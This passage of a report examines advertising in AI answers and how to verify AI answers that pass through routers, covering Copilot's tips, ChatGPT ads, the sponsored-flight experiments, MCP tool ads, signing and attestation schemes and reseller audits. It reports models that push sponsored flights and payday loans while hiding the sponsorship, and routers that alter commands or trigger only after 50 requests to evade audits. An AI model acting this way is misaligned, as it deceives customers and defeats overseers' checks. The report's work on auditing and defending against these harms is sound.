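Each explanation probably applies to different pull requests. GitHub had deliberately put tips in Copilot's own pull requests for about ten months. The change of March 24 then apparently let the same code run in pull requests that people had written, and GitHub may not have noticed. A logic error can therefore explain what happened to Manson's team, but not most of the 1.5 million cases if the new feature was only six days old. Rogers's explanation fits those better.

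Raycast's developers denied having an advertising deal with Microsoft. If nobody paid for the recommendation, GitHub had some basis for calling it a tip. But the sentence also promoted Copilot, which GitHub sells. Comcast had made a similar distinction when it denied that it was selling anything through its pop-ups about outdated modems. Most early voters in a small Windows Central reader poll considered the tips advertisements.

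### Text under somebody else's name

Payment matters less to the developers than where GitHub put the text. The author of a pull request uses its description to explain what changed and why, and reviewers rely on that explanation when deciding whether to accept the change. A reviewer who found a recommendation for Raycast there would reasonably assume the author had written it. If GitHub had shown the same sentence in a box beside the description, the reviewer would have attributed it to GitHub.

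Manson's colleague had authorised Copilot to correct a typo, not to speak for the team about other products. In 2007, a firewall inserted its code into people's MySpace comments, which also put text they hadn't written under their names, but that was an accident.

The promotion also lasts longer than an advertisement beside the text, which may change on the next visit. A sentence in a pull-request description stays in the project's record until someone deletes it, and other software may read it there. GitHub uses data from some Copilot plans to train Microsoft's AI models, and Windows Central speculated that future models might learn from such text to promote products on their own. Nobody has shown that this happened, and a company could filter out a repeated sentence fairly easily.

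The team could at least see the change and remove it. Public criticism ended the practice within a day, far faster than it ended Verizon's tracking header. This was because developers could easily find the evidence and GitHub depends on them as customers.

### How ads in ChatGPT work

In January 2026, two days after Google said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, OpenAI announced that it would put ads at the bottom of ChatGPT's answers (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI began testing them in the United States on February 9. By August 11, it had also launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

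Users of the free version and of Go, a subscription that cost $8 a month in the United States at the time of the announcement, may see the ads. More expensive plans have no ads. OpenAI excludes users who say they are under 18 or whose behaviour suggests they are. It also keeps ads away from conversations about health, politics and other sensitive subjects.

A user on ChatGPT's free plan might ask for help with a potluck dinner. After ChatGPT writes its answer, a separate system compares the conversation's topic and the user's apparent intent with the text of the available ads, the pages they link to and the audiences the advertisers have chosen. If several ads qualify, relevance and the advertisers' bids help determine which comes first. The user sees one labelled ad below the answer, perhaps for grocery delivery. OpenAI tells advertisers that each ad includes the advertiser's name and logo,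 a headline, a short description and an image.

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT cannot see the ad by default, so a user who wants to ask about it must first share it with the model through a menu. The conversation influences which ad appears beside the answer, but the model has no information about which ad that will be. If OpenAI keeps to this design, a grocery company cannot buy a favourable sentence in the answer. OpenAI promises that "Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers" and that advertisers cannot shape or rank those answers.

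Users can turn off personalisation to stop the system from drawing on past chats and ChatGPT's stored memories of them, but they will still see ads related to the current conversation. Free users can also remove ads altogether if they accept fewer messages and less access to features such as image generation.

OpenAI says that it never gives advertisers a user's chats, name or email address, and reports only totals such as views and clicks. But an advertiser may already have the address. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026) describes tests by the news site 404 Media, which bought ads in ChatGPT. Advertisers can upload lists of email addresses, phone numbers or phone advertising IDs, which OpenAI matches to accounts. They can target ads at the people on a list only if it has at least 25,000 matched users, and can use lists with fewer matches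 only to exclude people. OpenAI told 404 Media that it usually deletes the files within 24 hours and does not show advertisers who matched. The minimum makes it hard to single out one person, but these ads are less anonymous than ads chosen only by topic.

### What outside tests of ChatGPT's ads found

Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaé Metaxa audited ChatGPT's ads with 91 simulated accounts that represented users from different income and ethnic groups. They used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, or about one ad for every 35 conversations, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, a Brookings Institution article by Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026), also discusses who sees the ads.

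Retailers and companies in the information sector placed about 57% of the ads. The ads usually promoted a company rather than a particular product. The researchers found them "clearly separated from the LLM's response text", which supports OpenAI's description of where the ads appear.

Accounts representing lower-income users were more likely to receive ads. The odds of receiving one fell by 2% for every additional $1,000 of median household income, or by nearly a fifth for an extra $10,000. The researchers found no statistically significant link with race but cautioned that their sample was too small to be sure. They could not tell why income mattered. Advertisers' targeting or differences in what the simulated users talked about might explain it.

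SE Ranking, a company that sells search marketing tools, tested 50,000 prompts and found ads on 25–30% of commercial questions in ChatGPT, about the same share as in Google's AI Mode (Kitson (2026), in *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*). The two tests used different questions, so neither gives a general rate for ChatGPT users.

Neither result shows whether advertising affects the answers themselves. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* objects that users cannot find out, because they have no access to the model's training and could not detect a slight preference for one product. There is no evidence that OpenAI has introduced such a preference. The objection is still fair, because a clear label on the ad does not show users how OpenAI trained the model that wrote the answer above it.

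### Beside the answer, inside it or behind it

The word "advertising" covers several arrangements that affect an answer in different ways:

| Form | Example | What changes in the answer | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled ad beside the answer | ChatGPT's ads | Nothing, if the company keeps the two systems apart | An ad and its label |
| Promotion inside the text | Copilot's tips | It gains a recommendation | The recommendation, but not who added it |
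| Instruction to favour a product | A booking assistant told to prefer certain airlines | Which product it recommends and how it describes the others | An ordinary answer |

A reader can skip an ad below an answer without missing any of the answer. A promotion inside the text is harder to skip, although a careful reader may notice that it doesn't belong. An assistant instructed to favour a product may use no promotional language at all. It may recommend one flight over another, and the customer can't know what it would have recommended without the instruction. Wu and Bao (2025), in *Advertising in AI systems*, attribute this difficulty to AI answers varying from person to person and having no clear provenance.

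A company can also combine these forms, for example by instructing a model to include a sponsor's name in its answers and then labelling the result.

### Models that were told about sponsors

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how models behave when the company running them and the customer want different things. They set up 23 models as flight-booking assistants. In the *system prompt*, the instructions a company gives a model before the customer's message, they asked each model to prioritise certain airlines that paid the company a commission. They worded this as a suggestion, so a model could follow it or put the customer first.

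In the first experiment, the assistant could recommend either of two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer. They picked the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial so that a model's bias for or against a brand would not affect the result. Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time.

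In the second experiment, the customer had already asked to book a flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. Most models still brought up a sponsored alternative, often without mentioning the sponsorship. The table shows results for five of the models, averaged over customer types and reasoning settings.

| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Did not disclose the sponsorship when bringing up an alternative |
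|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen-3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the expensive flight least often of these five and hardly ever described a sponsored flight more favourably than the one the customer wanted, but it almost never disclosed the sponsorship. A company that tested only whether its assistant recommended good flights would have missed this. Across all models, 65% of such messages left out the sponsorship and 21% left out the price. The researchers found no false statements about the flights, so fact-checking the answers would not have revealed the bias.

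The models also treated customers differently. They recommended the expensive flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. To find out how much money mattered, Wu and colleagues varied the customer's wealth and the commission, and fitted this formula to the models' choices:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper price − sponsored price) ÷ wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored price

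Here α is the model's baseline tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, β measures how much the cost to the customer affects its recommendation, and γ measures how much the company's commission does. An extra $700 is 70% of a customer's money if they have $1,000 but only 0.35% if they have $200,000, so the cost term matters mostly for poorer customers. Most models responded to the customer's wealth, but fewer responded consistently to the commission. Many had a high α, apparently because mentioning the sponsorship was enough to make them recommend the flight, which left little room for a larger commission to have an effect.

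An instruction to consider only the customer's interests reduced sponsored recommendations in many models but not all. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often still recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the table, so current rates may differ. The experiments show that a booking site or other wrapper could get many models to promote sponsored options by adding a few sentences to the system prompt. They do not describe ChatGPT's ads, which OpenAI says involve no such instructions.

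### A replication and a simple defence

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials and the OpenAI models in 53.0%. When the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table, a request of about thirty tokens, the rates fell to 1.0% and 0%. A table puts the prices next to each other, which presumably makes the expensive flight harder to justify.

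Asking for a table of options before a recommendation is an easy defence for customers who suspect a bias. But it depends on the assistant having and showing all the options, and a company could leave out the cheaper flights. People who ask for a quick recommendation because they trust the assistant are also unlikely to ask for a table.

Comparing products doesn't protect a customer when the sponsored product is itself harmful. In another experiment, a customer in financial distress asked for advice and the sponsors were payday lenders, which offer short-term loans that can trap people in debt. The two OpenAI models promoted such a loan in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted any mention of the lenders' names or of such loans, even a negative one, but a check of 30 replies suggested that this inflated the figures by less than 2%.

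Maier and colleagues also found that small technical choices could badly distort the measurements. Another AI model judged whether each answer disclosed the sponsorship. When that model could see the assistant's private reasoning, it found the word "sponsoring" there and counted the sponsorship as disclosed, even though the customer was never told about it. The measured rate of undisclosed sponsorship was then 3%, compared with the roughly 96% suggested by the original experiments. An auditor who made the same mistake could wrongly clear a commercial assistant.

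### Whether people notice ads inside answers

*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and inserted ads into its answers. The software assigned each conversation to one of 576 topics, inferred the user's interests and personality from the chat, and picked a product at random from ten that suited the topic. It then prompted the model to mention the product, which stayed the same until the user changed the subject. Someone planning a holiday, for instance, might get an itinerary built around a sponsor's destination without learning of the alternatives.

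The researchers divided 179 participants among chatbots with no ads, unlabelled ads and labelled ads. Even with a disclosure, 49.15% of participants did not notice any ads. Many noticed the chatbot mentioning products but did not think of this as advertising. Few clicked on the disclosure, and several asked the chatbot about the ads instead.

Participants rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads. A company relying on such ratings would have concluded that the hidden ads improved its product. Once participants knew about the ads, they described the practice as manipulative and intrusive. A later article, *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026), adds that many participants thought the chatbot had influenced their decisions.

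The sample was small, and the disclosure was in a corner of the screen. A label directly on the promotional sentence might have worked better. But the result suggests that a general notice on the page is a poor way to disclose advertising inside an answer. People use an answer as advice while they read it, and many participants never connected the notice with the sentence it described.

### Ads that reach the agent first

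An agent's answer can contain advertising that neither the model's provider nor the agent's maker put there. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a tent. The agent calls another company's shopping tool, which returns five tents. The first comes with an affiliate link, which earns the tool's operator a commission if the user buys through it. The agent recommends that tent, and the user never sees the full list.

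*Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) looked for such advertising in November 2026 on 101,363 openly accessible servers. These servers offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. The researchers found evidence of ads on 579 servers (0.57%), and 226 returned ads in response to test queries. The practice is therefore still rare, although the researchers could not test servers that require a login.

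The operators of about half of the 226 servers had inserted ads themselves. Only 9.3% of the ads had an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9% of the links hid their destination. The ads changed with the question. For example, when the researchers added an intention to buy, many tools returned different ads but did not disclose them any better.

Even a labelled ad may reach the user without its label, because the model processes the label as ordinary text and can leave it out of its answer, as the booking assistants left out the sponsorship. Operators also have a financial reason not to label ads, because in experiments that Pouryousef and colleagues cite, agents were less likely to choose an item marked "Sponsored".

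The researchers propose giving each item a separate field that names the advertiser and states the commercial relationship. The user's software could display this field regardless of what the model wrote. A dishonest operator could leave the field empty, but the software could check it against the links, since many affiliate links contain a recognisable code.

### Paying for free access

OpenAI's main argument for advertising is that it helps pay for free users. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* lists about 800 million weekly users and a reported 35 million Plus and Pro subscribers, so roughly 4% of users were paying for those plans. It puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $20 billion and its estimated computing costs at more than $9 billion. Without ads, OpenAI might have to give free users a weaker model or fewer messages, and people who cannot afford a subscription would lose the most.

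Many users seem willing to accept ads in exchange for free access. In Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, 83% of 409 panel members said they would keep using free AI services that showed ads, and 6% said they would switch to a paid version. Panel members disliked ads that blurred the line between information and promotion. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its ads had not affected measures of users' trust and that few people dismissed them, but it gave no figures.

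OpenAI has a better case than AT&T, which defended its hotspot ads in the same way. OpenAI tells people about the ads in advance, labels them, offers a free alternative, and sells space on its own pages rather than on other companies'.

It is unclear whether OpenAI will keep ads out of ChatGPT's answers as it comes to depend on ad revenue. In 2024 Sam Altman called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling". The University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) asks whether voluntary safeguards will last once advertising is central to the business.

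Early results give OpenAI a reason to look for more effective formats. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, calculated that a click on a ChatGPT ad would have to cost about $0.26 to give advertisers the same return as Google's search ads. One advertiser had paid $1.72, although a single account may not be typical and prices in a new market can change quickly. If advertisers find the clicks aren't worth the money, OpenAI will have to charge less, show more ads or make them more persuasive.

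Placing promotions inside the answers could make them more persuasive, and the experiment by Tang and colleagues suggests that many users would not notice. OpenAI has publicly ruled this out, and it could lose subscribers as well as free users if it broke that promise. Someone who doubts the promise can choose the free version without ads, but OpenAI says that going without ads does not change how ChatGPT answers, so this choice would not remove a commercial bias from the model.

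## How to check that an AI answer arrived unchanged

A browser rejects an HTTPS page if anyone has altered it on the way. An agent that receives an answer through a router has no such check, because its encrypted connection ends at the router. An equivalent of HTTPS for AI answers would have to protect the answer all the way from the provider to the customer, no matter how many companies handle it in between.

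Email had a similar problem, since several servers may handle a message and each can change it. Under a standard called DKIM, the sender's mail system signs the message, and the recipient's system checks the signature with a public key that the sender's domain publishes. Several proposals would sign AI answers in a similar way. The alternatives are to verify the router's program, inspect commands before they run, or compare many answers with those of the official model.

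### Signing a tool call

Luo and colleagues built a signing system called sign-c. The provider runs a small signing program in front of the model, and the developer runs a checking program beside the agent. With the earlier example of a failing build that needs the package lodash, it works as follows:

1. The developer's program signs the agent's request and sends it to the provider through the router.
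2. The model returns a tool call with an identifier, the tool name `run` and the input `npm install lodash`. The provider's program takes these fields, together with the reason the model stopped writing, and computes a hash from them.
3. It combines this hash with a hash of the request and the numbers of the session and turn, and signs the result with the provider's private key.
4. A dishonest router changes one letter of the package name.
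5. The developer's program computes the hash again from the call that arrived. The result differs from the signed one, so the program rejects the call before the agent can run it.

In the notation of Luo and colleagues, the provider signs

b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

where s is the session, t the turn, q the request, c the tool calls and H the hash function. The session and turn numbers stop a router from replaying a genuine command from an earlier turn. The function κ reduces a message to a standard form. Honest routers often change the order of fields or the spacing when they forward a message, and a signature over the exact bytes would fail each time.

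A router could also delete the signature so that the answer looks like it came from a provider that doesn't sign. The developer's program therefore needs a record, made in advance, of which providers sign. It can fetch this information directly from each provider's website over TLS, or the program's maker can build it in. A missing signature from a provider that signs then counts as a failure. The router can still refuse to forward the answer, but the developer would notice that.

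Luo and colleagues tested sign-c on a widely used open-source router. Sign-c rejected every altered response, accepted every unaltered one, and added 0.0167% to the response time.

The system signs only what the agent executes. A router could still insert a product recommendation into the model's explanation, and a program that extracts a decision from the explanation would have no protection unless someone extended the scheme to that text. A signature also doesn't stop the router from copying passwords, so sign-c has an optional layer that encrypts everything in the message except the details needed for forwarding, such as the model's name.

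### Streaming, filters and altered questions

Signing the whole answer would protect the explanation too, but models usually send their answers in pieces, and the provider can't sign a complete answer before it exists. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes linking the pieces in a chain of hashes. The chain starts with a hash of the request. Each further value is a hash of the previous value and the next piece:

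chainᵢ = hash(chainᵢ₋₁, hash(i, pieceᵢ))

The provider signs the last value. If a router drops, adds or reorders pieces, the customer's software computes a different last value, so the signature check fails.

This check comes too late for an agent that runs a command as soon as it arrives. Guan's design lets the provider sign checkpoints during the answer, so a careful agent could wait for the next checkpoint before acting. *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) describes a design with two signatures. The first arrives before the text and names the provider and model, so software can reject the wrong source before displaying anything. The second arrives after the text and covers it. If the connection drops between the two, the software reports an incomplete answer, because a lost connection is not evidence of forgery.

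Permitted changes also break signatures. If a company's gateway deletes phone numbers from answers before employees see them, the provider's signature no longer matches. In Guan's design, the gateway signs a receipt that links the hash of the original answer to the hash of the edited one, and the employee's software decides whether to trust that gateway. OpenRouter's JSON repair could come with such a receipt. The receipt identifies who changed the answer but does not show that the change was reasonable. The software must also wait for the complete answer, because checkpoints apply only to an unedited stream.

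A router could instead alter the question and return the provider's correctly signed answer to the altered version. Flores's signature therefore includes a hash of the request as the provider received it. But many routers add instructions or search results that the customer has agreed to, so a mismatch produces a report without blocking the answer, and the customer still has to find out what the router added.

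*VeriRouter* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses routers that choose the model and add private instructions. The system uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The router commits in advance to an index that determines which models are eligible for a question, and to a stock of text it may add. An independent auditor reviews both. For each request, the router proves that it chose an eligible model and added only approved text. The provider signs the request and the answer.

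The provider's signature takes 3.84 milliseconds on average. The proofs take about 22 seconds for the choice of model and 4 seconds for the added text, but the whole system added only 4.08 seconds to each turn of a conversation, presumably because the router can compute much of the proof while the model is answering. When the router chose the model only once per conversation, the delay fell to 0.11 seconds per turn.

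A large router could use such a system to support a promise that it picks models in the customer's interest. But the proof would show only that the router followed its approved rules. If the auditor had accepted a rule that favoured a model with a higher commission, a router following that rule would still pass.

### What a signature proves about the model

Flores stresses that a valid signature does not show that the named model produced the answer. A provider that secretly used a cheaper model could still sign the answer with the expensive model's name. The software would accept it, but the customer would have lasting evidence of a false statement, which customers lack now.

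Signatures work much better against resellers. A seller that passes off GLM-4-9B as GPT-5 cannot produce OpenAI's signature, so a customer's software would reject the first answer without needing a statistical test. But the provider has to name its models precisely, because if one name covers several versions, a signature can't show which of them answered.

### No major provider signs its answers yet

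Liu and colleagues noted in April 2026 that AI answers were not signed, and Flores wrote in August that they still carried no verifiable statement of what had produced them. No major provider appears to have introduced signatures since then. *Feature Request*, a customer's post on OpenAI's forum, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic sign every reply so that resellers cannot alter or dilute it.

At least one small host signs its responses. EigenLabs' *Verify Signature* explains that every response from its EigenAI service carries a signature over a network number, the model's name, the prompt and the output, joined without separators. A customer can check it with a few lines of code. But because nothing marks where the prompt ends and the output begins, a router could add words to the end of the prompt and pass them off as the start of the answer. Flores avoids this by signing the length of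 the answer too. The EigenAI signature, as documented, also covers only the text of messages and not tool calls, where an altered answer can do the most damage.

Larger providers probably have reasons other than the delay of a few milliseconds for not signing their answers. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* (2026) argues that a workable defence has to suit the incentives of users, routers and providers. Signatures would protect a provider's reputation against counterfeit models, but they would also give customers lasting proof of every bad answer, which a provider may not want. Most customers who connect directly to the provider would gain little, because TLS already protects their answers.

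OpenAI and Anthropic could each add a signature and a check without waiting for a common standard, because each controls the software at both ends. OpenAI makes both its models and the Codex agent, and Anthropic makes both its models and Claude Code. Flores's proposal is a draft by one engineer, has no official standing, and expires in February 2027 unless he renews it.

### AEGIS: a router whose operator cannot read the traffic

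Xie and colleagues designed a router called AEGIS that needs no help from the provider. It runs in an *enclave*, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that even the operator cannot read or change what happens inside. The hardware can also produce an *attestation*, a signed statement that identifies the program running there by its hash, called a *measurement*.

Only the part of AEGIS that handles prompts and answers runs in the enclave. Customer accounts, billing and the choice of provider account stay in the ordinary part of the router, which the operator controls. A request passes through these steps:

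1. The operator publishes the enclave program's source code and measurement, and records them in a public log to which people can add entries but from which nobody can remove them.
2. The customer, or the customer's coding agent, reads the code and builds the program from it. If the result has the published measurement and the log contains the entry, a small checking program on the customer's computer stores the measurement.
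3. At the start of a session, the checking program sends the enclave a new random number. The enclave returns an attestation containing the measurement, the random number and a hash of the certificate for this connection.
4. The checking program sends the prompt only if all three are correct. Otherwise it sends nothing.
5. The ordinary part of the router selects a provider and an account. It can choose only from a list of destinations built into the enclave program, so it cannot divert the prompt to an address of its own.
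6. The enclave forwards the prompt unchanged, returns the answer unchanged, and gives the operator only the token counts, timing and status needed for billing.

The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old attestation, and the certificate hash ties the attestation to the connection that will carry the prompt. If the operator shows one customer a harmless program and another customer a different one, the public log will contain evidence of it.

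An attestation identifies a program but does not show that the program is trustworthy, so somebody has to read the code. Xie and colleagues therefore kept the part that handles prompts to 851 lines. By a broader count, AEGIS has 1,236 lines, compared with 10,434 for the most similar open-source gateway. To test whether a coding agent could do the review, they planted ten faults in a small sample of the code. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. The two that Codex missed concerned where a request could go and who could choose the model, so one automated review is not enough.

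AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. An ordinary router running the same code added 3.7, so the protection itself accounted for about 2. A 4-megabyte request took an extra 183 milliseconds. These delays are small compared with the second or so a model takes to answer.

Every byte stays inside the verified connection, so an agent can safely act on an early command without waiting for a final signature. However, the enclave cannot repair JSON, shorten long prompts or convert one provider's format into another's. A gateway that does these things inside an enclave can prove which program made the changes, but the customer can no longer verify that the provider's answer arrived unchanged.

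Phala sells access to models through an attested gateway and issues a signed receipt for each response. Xie and colleagues criticised gateways of this kind for letting customers verify them only after sending the prompt. Phala's documentation now tells customers to check the attestation first.

### What AEGIS leaves out

AEGIS depends on the provider being honest. If the provider answers with a cheaper model or adds a recommendation, the enclave delivers that answer unchanged. AEGIS also depends on the hardware working as promised, although researchers have broken other enclaves by measuring their side effects or exploiting flaws in processors. The prototype runs on Amazon's cloud, so customers have to trust Amazon's hardware instead of the router's operator.

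The operator still decides which account and approved provider handle a request, and can refuse to serve it, but it cannot change the model's name inside the request. It can also see the size and timing of the encrypted pieces, and researchers have previously reconstructed parts of AI answers from such patterns.

AEGIS's protection also ends at the next company in the chain. Xie and colleagues tested it with three destinations, one of which was OpenRouter. A customer using that route would know that AEGIS had passed the answer on unchanged, but OpenRouter or any company behind it could have altered the answer before it reached AEGIS. To cover a chain of routers, each one would need to run an attested program, whereas a provider's signature would cover the whole chain.

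An anonymous reseller that profits from swapping models has no reason to install AEGIS. Attestation is more useful to an operator that wants to prove its honesty, and to customers who refuse to use routers without it.

### Checks on the customer's own computer

Developers can limit the damage without waiting for providers or routers. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* reports Liu and colleagues' tests of three measures. A policy gate blocks commands that download from websites or install packages outside an approved list. Anomaly screening scores each command and flags unusual ones. A local log records what the agent sent and received.

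The gate did best, stopping all the straightforward attacks and rarely blocking a harmless command, but it stopped none of the attacks the researchers designed to get past it. Screening caught about nine in ten straightforward attacks and about half of the disguised ones, with more false alarms than the gate. These results come from artificial examples, so they may not match performance against real routers. Fu and colleagues tested an approved list and a review by a second AI model on Claude Code, and found that these also helped only partly.

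Checks that judge whether a command looks dangerous cannot show that the model produced it, as Help Net Security points out. If a router replaces a safe command with a different one that looks safe, the replacement will pass. These checks are still worth having, because they also catch harmful commands that come from the model itself, which would carry a valid signature.

The local log does not prevent attacks, but after an incident a developer can use it to find which sessions used a suspect router and which passwords to replace. Unlike the local log, the public log in AEGIS records versions of the router's program and contains no customer messages.

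### Comparing two sets of answers

Customers can also test a service from outside by comparing its answers with those of a model they trust. A model's wording varies, so one pair of answers reveals little. A two-sample test compares many answers from each source and checks whether the two sets differ more than two sets from the same source normally would.

Suppose an auditor repeatedly asks for the name of a colour. The official model answers "blue" 60% of the time and "green" 40%. The reseller's model answers "blue" 90% of the time and "green" 10%. Two random answers from the official model match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and two from the reseller with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. One answer from each matches with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. The test combines these three numbers:

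distance = 0.52 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18

If both services ran the same model with the same settings, the true distance would be zero, but a sample would still give a slightly different number by chance. The auditor can shuffle all the answers into two random groups many times and see how often a distance at least as large as the measured one appears. If it almost never does, the services probably differ.

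*Model Equality Testing* (2024) applied this idea to AI services. Long answers rarely match exactly, so it counted how many characters would have to change to turn one answer into another. *DiFR* (2025) notes that this test needs only the answers, whereas a rank-based test needs a copy of the reference model on the auditor's own computer. The rank-based test therefore can't be used for models such as GPT-5 or Claude, whose developers keep the weights private.

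Even the simpler test requires access to the official service, so the people most exposed to substitution are often the least able to test for it. Developers in China, for example, can't easily collect official answers from OpenAI.

### An audit of 20 resellers

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, audited 20 services that resold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They sent these services and the official ones the same factual questions, which the official models answered correctly and cheaper models tended to miss. Seven of the ten low-priced services gave noticeably different answers from the official ones for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more. If price made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the link with price is suggestive at best.

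When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of service and model, seven results switched between suspicious and normal. Some services may have changed what they ran, and some results near the threshold may have crossed it by chance. A single audit is therefore weak evidence of how a reseller will behave next month.

The audit also found problems that comparing answers would have missed. For identical requests, five services reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official one. They may have added hidden text to the prompt or inflated the count, but the researchers could not tell which. They confirmed that one of these services billed for the extra tokens. In the first round, four services also returned tool calls even though the request had forbidden them. A customer's software could check for both problems on ordinary traffic with little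 extra work.

The researchers found no confirmed malicious insertions in 3,332 responses to requests for code and set-up instructions. The Liu study did find nine malicious routers, but it covered different sellers and let a full agent run commands, so the results don't contradict each other. The 3,332 responses are also weaker evidence than they may seem, because an even split would give only about 167 per service. A service that altered one answer in a hundred at random would have had a 19% chance of altering none of those 167.

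### How many probes an audit needs

That 19% follows from a short calculation. If a router alters a share p of its answers at random, one test request, or probe, receives an unaltered answer with probability 1 − p. All of n independent probes do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one altered answer is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To make this at least 95%, an auditor needs n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) probes, or roughly 3 ÷ p when p is small.

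| Share of answers altered | Probes for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A researcher or a large customer can afford about 3,000 probes, but not every developer who wants to try a new router can. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises an altered answer on sight. That may be true of a malicious command, but a substituted model often gives a good answer, so detecting occasional substitution takes many more probes.

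The calculation also assumes that the router picks which answers to alter at random. One router in the Liu study inserted commands only after the first 50 requests. Suppose an auditor opened 300 accounts with this router and sent 10 requests from each. None of the 3,000 probes would reach the trigger, so p would be zero for each and the chance of detection would also be zero. A single account that sent more than 50 requests would have a better chance of detecting the inserted commands.

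Auditors can imitate a trigger they know about, but a router can limit its changes to a condition they are unlikely to guess, or to one customer whose traffic they cannot reproduce. Sending more probes does not help if none of them triggers a change. A signature avoids this problem because the customer's software checks every real answer, including any the router altered.

### Wrappers and platforms as end points

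All these methods assume a trustworthy source at one end and a customer at the other. With a wrapper, the provider's customer is the company that builds the product, rather than the person using it. A booking site, for example, could instruct a model to favour certain airlines. Even if the provider signs the model's answer, an attested router delivers it unchanged, and the site's software verifies the signature and the attestation, the traveller still receives a recommendation that the site arranged.

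The site could pass the signature on to the traveller, but the signature would cover a request that included the site's private instructions. The traveller could check it only if the site revealed those instructions or an auditor had approved them in advance. The site could also replace the answer with its own, since travellers may not know whose model the site uses and so have no reason to expect that company's signature.

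On a platform such as ChatGPT, the company that provides the model also controls how its answers are displayed. OpenAI could sign every answer to confirm that the text came from OpenAI, but the signature would be just as valid if OpenAI had trained the model to prefer an advertiser's product.

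## Who may authorise a change: an internet standard and current law

A signature can show that somebody changed an AI answer on the way to the customer, but not whether the customer wanted the change. People often pay an intermediary to make changes. A gateway converts answers from one provider's format into another's so a company can switch models without rewriting its software. A hotel chain translates its chatbot's answers for foreign guests. A bank tells its assistant never to recommend particular shares, and a school removes advice on self-harm.

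The law sometimes calls for such changes. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, to ban AI systems made to produce intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers general tools if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the maker has no reasonable safeguards. The regulation lists output controls and content filters as possible safeguards.

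A model's developer shapes its answers through training and instructions before an intermediary gets involved. In comments to the FTC, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) argued that models without this shaping are unfit for many useful tasks. A ban on all alteration would therefore remove much of what makes these products useful. A workable rule must specify whose permission an intermediary needs and whom it has to tell.

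### The conditions internet engineers set in 2002

Around 2001, engineers proposed Open Pluggable Edge Services, a common framework for services that edit web content at a proxy between the website and the reader. A proxy could scan pages for viruses, translate them, shrink them for slow connections or add local weather to a news page. The proposal divided the IETF. One critic called it "deeply evil", and CDT, which later opposed NebuAd, warned that readers would be less certain what had happened to a page on its way to them.

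The Internet Architecture Board responded with RFC 3238. In this document, Floyd and Daigle (2002), in *IAB Architectural and Policy Considerations for Open Pluggable Edge Services*, listed conditions that any standard for such services should meet. The document is informational and not itself a standard. Three of its conditions also suit AI intermediaries:

- **Consent:** the reader or the website must explicitly authorise the service.
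- **Notice:** the framework must help both of them detect what the intermediary does, so that they can respond if it does something wrong.
- **Access:** if the website offers an unedited version, the intermediary must not prevent the reader from getting it.

Floyd and Daigle required consent from only one side but did not think this was enough, because a person who authorises a service in the network does not control it. They imagined a reader who requests a paper on computer viruses by the security researcher Steve Bellovin and learns that it has failed a virus scan. The paper may contain a virus, whether or not Bellovin put it there on purpose. The scanner may have mistaken a paper about viruses for a virus, or somebody may have hacked the scanner to block everything Bellovin writes. The reader can't easily tell which explanation is right. Bellovin has the strongest reason to find out,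 but he first has to know that the scanner rejected his paper.

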